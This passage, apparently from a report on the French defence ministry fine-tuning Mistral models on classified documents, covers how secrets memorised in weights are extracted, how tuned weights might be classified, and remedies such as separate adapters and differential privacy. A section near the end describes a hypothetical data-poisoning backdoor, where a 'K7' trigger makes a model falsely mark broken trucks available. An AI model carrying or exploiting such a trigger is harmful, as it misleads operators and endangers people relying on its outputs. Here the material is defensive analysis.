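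Mistral is also adapting its most advanced model, Mistral Large 4, for security work. In October 2026 it gave Orange Cyberdefense early access to a version for penetration testing, vulnerability analysis and incident response, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026). The ministry could buy a version like this for its cyber command and train it further on its own incident reports.

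Neither party has said whether the ministry uses Forge. Mistral's April page on its work with AMIAD lists research themes but no training techniques. The uses Thierry reports would probably need different techniques. An assistant that drafts arms contracts needs retrieval, because procurement rules change and an official has to check each clause against the current text. Naval planning could use reinforcement learning if the navy has a simulator that can score a proposed route. For Pendragon, the robotic unit, supervised examples could pair a commander's orders with the correct list of tasks for each robot, as the truck example pairs a note with a form.

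## What happens to secrets a model has learned

A classified document has a marking, an entry in a register and a limited list of readers. If the ministry trains a model on that document, some of the content may end up in the weights, where none of those controls works. Anyone who can query the model can then try to extract that content, including people who were not allowed to read the document.

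### Two offices and one model

At a hypothetical naval base, the repair office holds fault reports and the operations office holds patrol orders, including one that sends a frigate to sea on 14 March. Staff in both offices are cleared for Secret information, but *Instruction ministérielle n°900* (2021), the Ministère des Armées' rulebook on secrecy, allows each office to read only what it needs for its work.

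To save money, the ministry fine-tunes one assistant on both offices' files. A technician asks it to draft a schedule for repairing the frigate's sonar, and the draft includes the deadline "before departure on 14 March", a date from the patrol order. The technician did nothing wrong, and the document server has no record of anyone opening the order, so the security officer has little chance of noticing the leak.

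In the United States, the Pentagon reportedly plans to have companies train models on classified data. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, has warned that this could cause the same problem. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, he said that if the whole department shared one model, staff could get information they weren't cleared to see.

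Telling the assistant not to give technicians patrol dates would leave the dates in its weights, and a differently worded question might still reveal them. An engineer also can't simply block access to the part of the model that holds the patrol orders. According to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), cleanly separating privileged knowledge from a model's general abilities is nearly impossible without degrading the model.

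### How researchers measure memorisation

The simplest test is to give a model the text that came before a secret and see whether it produces the secret. A correct answer doesn't prove memorisation, though, because the model might have guessed or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, deal with this by comparing the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. They estimate the memorised information in a text $x$, in bits, as

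$$m(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to every day of the year for the frigate's departure, while the fine-tuned model assigns a probability of one half to 14 March. Then $m = \log_2(365/2) \approx 7.5$ bits, out of the 8.5 needed to specify the date.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the training data in two, trains a model on each half, and uses each model as the other's reference. Both models learn the naval abbreviations, so these cancel out, but a date that appears in only one half remains.

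Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random sequences. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 in an experiment with random labels.

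Even the lowest figure leaves plenty of room for secrets. The LoRA add-on in the truck example had about 187 million numbers, so it could store about 19 megabytes at 0.8 bits per number, or about 84 megabytes at 3.6 bits. These totals are rough because the rates don't come from LoRA add-ons, but a patrol date takes up only about one byte.

Morris and colleagues also found that models store less about individual examples and rely more on general patterns once the training data exceeds their capacity. This is somewhat reassuring about the vast text collections used in initial training, but much less so about fine-tuning, which typically uses a small collection of valuable documents.

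### What makes a secret easier to recover

A fine-tuned model is much more likely to reproduce a secret that appeared many times in its training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 ordinary training examples, with each of these secrets appearing between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four small models with LoRA, then gave each model the words that preceded a secret. From Llama 3.2 1B they recovered 16.4 per cent of the secrets that had appeared five times, 64.4 per cent of those that had appeared ten times and 94.7 per cent of those that had appeared twenty times. From Gemma 3 1B they recovered 7.7 per cent of the secrets that had appeared twenty times and 61.7 per cent of those that had appeared fifty times.

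Those groups contained different secrets, so the researchers also tested the same 50 secrets at every frequency in Gemma 2 2B. They recovered none after one appearance, 36 per cent after five and 90 per cent after ten.

A secret can be extracted from a model even if it appeared only once in the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports a much worse result for the same Llama model: 33.5 per cent of phone numbers that had appeared once were recovered, and 44.8 per cent from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Differences in training probably explain much of the gap. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation increases with higher learning rates (larger training steps), smaller datasets and longer training. It kept rising until the model had trained for roughly ten times as long as it needed to do best on unseen text.

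Stopping at that point removes much of the memorisation, but it helps least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise predictable text, such as the departure date in a standard patrol order.

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) repeated each training text up to 20 times. At 20 repetitions, more than half of the output from a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 model counted as paraphrased copying, compared with almost none from the LoRA version. This seems to conflict with Noor and colleagues' results, but the two studies used different prompts. Wang and Li let the models write freely from an empty prompt, while Noor and colleagues supplied the words before each secret. A technician who names a frigate and asks for its schedule is prompting the model more as Noor and colleagues did. LoRA therefore seems to reduce accidental copying, but not enough to make an add-on safe to share.

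Model size has no simple effect either. Wang and Li found that larger models copied more after full fine-tuning but not after LoRA, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect when they stopped training at the best point.

A model can even learn details that it never had to write. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital reports to produce follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the inputs but not in the plans. Given the preceding text and the first letter of a name, Llama 3.2 1B completed 91 names correctly, compared with 25 before fine-tuning. Both totals covered just 15 different names, so the leak was fairly weak. Repetition explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in which names came out, so it is a poor guide to which secrets are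 safe when they appear only in the inputs.

None of these attacks needs access to the training files, and most need only the ability to query the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can do more, for instance by comparing the tuned model with the original. Testing can show that a model leaks, but it can't show that a particular secret is safe. Noor and colleagues tried to use three standard memorisation scores to predict which secrets they would recover. The best predictor reached 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

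### Whether the weights are classified

The ministry's secrecy instruction dates from 2021. Its rules on preparing classified material do not name trained models, but several of them fit quite well:

- A collection that contains information at different levels takes the highest of those levels. It can take a higher one still if the combination reveals more than the parts.
- An extract keeps the level of its source, unless the head of the author's organisation decides otherwise.
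- A storage device keeps the highest level of anything it has ever held until the authorities have declassified all of it, because someone may be able to recover erased files.
- The decision to accredit a computer system also counts as the decision to classify it.

The storage rule is the closest match because nobody can show that an erased disk is empty or that tuned weights contain no recoverable secrets. By that reasoning, a model trained on Secret documents should be classified Secret, and adding a single Très Secret document should raise the whole model to that level. A model that learned only to fill in forms might contain nothing sensitive, but the ministry would need a better test than the ones available to justify a lower classification.

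Under the instruction, the criminal law on defence secrets covers information only if it is visibly marked, with special arrangements where marking is physically impossible. The ministry should therefore mark each file of tuned weights, because an administrator could otherwise reasonably mistake an add-on for ordinary software.

American rules leave a similar gap. In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the US classification system, issued guidance that prohibits staff from entering classified information into AI systems that are connected to the internet or lack the right accreditation (ISOO, 2026). The guidance doesn't specify what classification level a model takes after training on such information. Federal regulations require US contractors to carry the markings of their sources over to new documents (eCFR), but it is debatable whether a file of weights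 is a document. Everforth ECS, an American contractor, says that models trained on sensitive data inherit the data's classification. This is a company's opinion, not a rule, but it is the cautious reading in both countries.

If the weights are Secret, ordinary maintenance becomes harder:

- **Copying.** An add-on of less than half a gigabyte fits on any memory stick. To move one from Asgard to a frigate, the ministry would have to treat the stick as a classified object and accredit the ship's server for Secret information.
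- **Export.** A drone sold to another country could not include a model trained on French secrets without a decision to share them. If the training data included documents marked Spécial France, the ministry would need a separate version trained without them, even for an ally.
- **Repair.** A computer maker normally takes back a failed disk under warranty. The ministry would have to keep or destroy the disk and pay for a new one.
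- **Return to the supplier.** Mistral could not take a faulty tuned model back to its own offices. The ministry could try to reproduce the fault in the original model with invented data, or bring cleared engineers to the machine.

### Keeping the secrets apart

The most direct remedy for the naval base is to train two add-ons on the same base model, one for each office. The technician's add-on is never trained on the patrol order, so no question can get the date out of it. If an office later has to withdraw a document, the ministry can delete that office's add-on and train a new one without the document, leaving the other office's add-on unchanged.

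Researchers have built several systems that use add-ons to control who can access what a model has learned. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which assigns add-ons to access levels and combines the ones a user is allowed to use. Somebody has to maintain all of these add-ons. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, use a digital token to unlock an add-on, and give users without the right token an answer that hides personal data. The software that checks the token must therefore be trustworthy.

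Add-ons for each clearance level would not have helped the naval base, because both offices had the same clearance. The ministry would need one for each group of people with the same need to know, and those groups overlap. With five sets of files, there are $2^5 - 1 = 31$ possible combinations of access. Storing 31 add-ons is easy, but testing and accrediting them would take a lot of work. Training one add-on per set of files and combining them as needed would take less, though the ministry would still have to check that the combinations behave properly. It would also lose some of the benefit of pooling data, which Rondepierre wanted in order to combine intelligence with logistics.

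Retrieval that checks permissions keeps secrets out of the model's weights. The system looks up the technician's access rights, then searches only the files they may read. Withdrawing a document takes effect at once, and the base model's classification need not rise. Fortune (2026) describes a small group of companies that build carefully controlled retrieval around commercial models so that organisations, including those in American defence, can use the models without exposing secrets.

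The search must exclude files the user may not open before the model receives any text, since a model given the patrol order may reveal it in an answer. Wrong permission labels or a shared store of earlier answers can still cause leaks. Retrieval also does little to teach the model jargon and format. The ministry could teach these by fine-tuning the model on real notes in which clerks have replaced the dates, places and names with invented ones. Combining retrieval with this fine-tuning is probably the best choice for most office work, because the model learns how to write a repair schedule and gets the facts from files the user may open.

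### Reducing what the model memorises

Some tasks will still need training on real secrets. Intelligence analysts, for example, may want a model that recognises patterns across thousands of reports. For such tasks, the ministry can try to limit what the model stores.

Removing duplicates takes little effort and should come first, given how strongly repetition affects recovery. But a frigate's departure date may appear in a patrol order, a fuel request and a letter to the harbour master, and a program that looks for repeated text will keep all three because the documents are different. Blacking out the date may not protect it either. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers accurately reconstructed removed details from the surrounding text.

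Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result. During training, the software caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example, $A$ the training procedure, and $S$ any set of possible models. The method guarantees that

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

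A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for that protection to fail. Noor and colleagues recovered no secrets at $\varepsilon = 5$, but the models performed much worse. The table shows the number of secrets recovered in 2,400 attempts and each model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Model | Recovered, ordinary training | Recovered, differential privacy | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, differential privacy |
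|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 831 | 0 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,096 | 0 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 175 | 0 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 129 | 0 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma's final score is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. Capping each example's influence without adding noise kept the accuracy but did not reliably stop the leaks.

The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than a reader might assume from the zeros in the table. At $\varepsilon = 5$, one example can make an outcome $e^5$, or about 148, times more likely. For a secret that appears in $k$ examples, $\varepsilon$ grows to roughly $k\varepsilon$, so at fifty appearances the factor is about $e^{250}$ and the guarantee is worthless. The protection Noor and colleagues observed for repeated secrets is therefore an experimental result, which a better attack could overturn.

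Unlearning is meant to remove a secret after training. Szep and colleagues tested a version in which further training lowers the model's confidence in a list of names. They also tried preference training, which trains the model to prefer a masked text to the original. Both methods balanced secrecy and usefulness more consistently than differential privacy. Differential privacy was hard to train, but it did best in one test on the hospital reports, where it cut leaks by more than 60 per cent. Combining preference training with differential privacy did not give the advantages of both.

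To use unlearning, the ministry would need a list of what the model should forget, which would itself be highly sensitive. It would also have no proof that the secret was gone. If a patrol order entered the training data by mistake, the safe response would be to go back to an earlier copy of the model and retrain it without the order.

Two newer methods need no such list. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues penalise a model during training whenever it becomes much more confident about a word than a second model trained on the other half of the data. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of accuracy. Segal and colleagues compare two models as the models generate an answer. In their example, a model that has memorised a digit gives it a probability of 91 per cent, while the other model gives it 10 per cent. An older method, which takes the lower probability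 for each digit and rescales, still gives the memorised digit 53 per cent. Using relative probabilities reduces this to 15 per cent, and their full method adds further smoothing.

Both methods depend on keeping the secret out of one model's training data. If the frigate's departure date appears in documents on both sides of the split, both models can memorise it, and comparing them won't reveal anything unusual. The ministry would have to group documents by ship or mission before dividing them, which requires people who know what the documents are about.

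### Poisoned training data

Training data can also teach a model harmful behaviour. Suppose a dishonest contractor adds a few dozen workshop notes that mention a sealant called K7, each paired with a form that lists the truck as available. The fine-tuned model may learn to list any truck as available when a note mentions K7, even if the gearbox is broken. Researchers call this data poisoning, and they call the phrase that sets off the behaviour a trigger.

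Local hosting does not prevent this poisoning, because the server is working as its owners intended. The poisoned notes arrive on the same inspected media as the good ones, and a virus scanner finds only ordinary text. An air gap makes it harder for an outsider to use the model afterwards, but a mechanic who writes "K7" in good faith would still set off the trigger. The base model could also be poisoned before it reaches France's infrastructure.

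Ordinary tests are likely to miss it. If K7 appears in one note in 10,000, the chance that a random test of 400 notes includes it at all is

$$1 - 0.9999^{400} \approx 0.04.$$

The ministry can reduce the risk by recording where every training example came from and limiting how many come from one source. It can also train a second model without a doubtful source and compare the two. Differential privacy helps against one bad example but much less against several dozen. For decisions that matter, such as which vehicles can leave tomorrow, somebody should check the original notes as well as the forms.

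### Who owns the tuned weights

A tuned model combines Mistral's original weights with changes learned from the ministry's data. LoRA stores these in separate files, so a contract could easily leave the base model with Mistral and give the add-on to the ministry. Full fine-tuning produces one file, but anyone with both versions can subtract the old weights from the new to find the changes. In either case, the changes are useless without the base model, so the ministry also needs a lasting right to use it.

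Neither party has published terms on ownership or reuse. The Pentagon's plan is a partial comparison. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres, the department would keep ownership of its data, and company staff would see that data only in rare cases and with clearance. Owning the data does not settle who owns a model trained on it, and neither The Decoder nor Engadget reports who would own the model.

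Mistral's staff will gain experience from the work whatever the contract says. An engineer who learns that a certain mixture of training examples works well for satellite images will remember it on the next project. Rondepierre presented this experience as part of a fair exchange, and using it need not reveal any secrets.

Reusing the weights or the training documents in a commercial product would be far more dangerous. A less obvious but similar danger would arise if Mistral trained another model on thousands of sample answers from the tuned model, because some of them could contain memorised details. Secrecy law already forbids passing classified information to Mistral's other customers. For unclassified material, such as most maintenance records, the ministry would need a clause that covers the model's answers as well as its weights. It could enforce that clause much more easily if all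 the fine-tuning took place on its own machines, where it can check what leaves.
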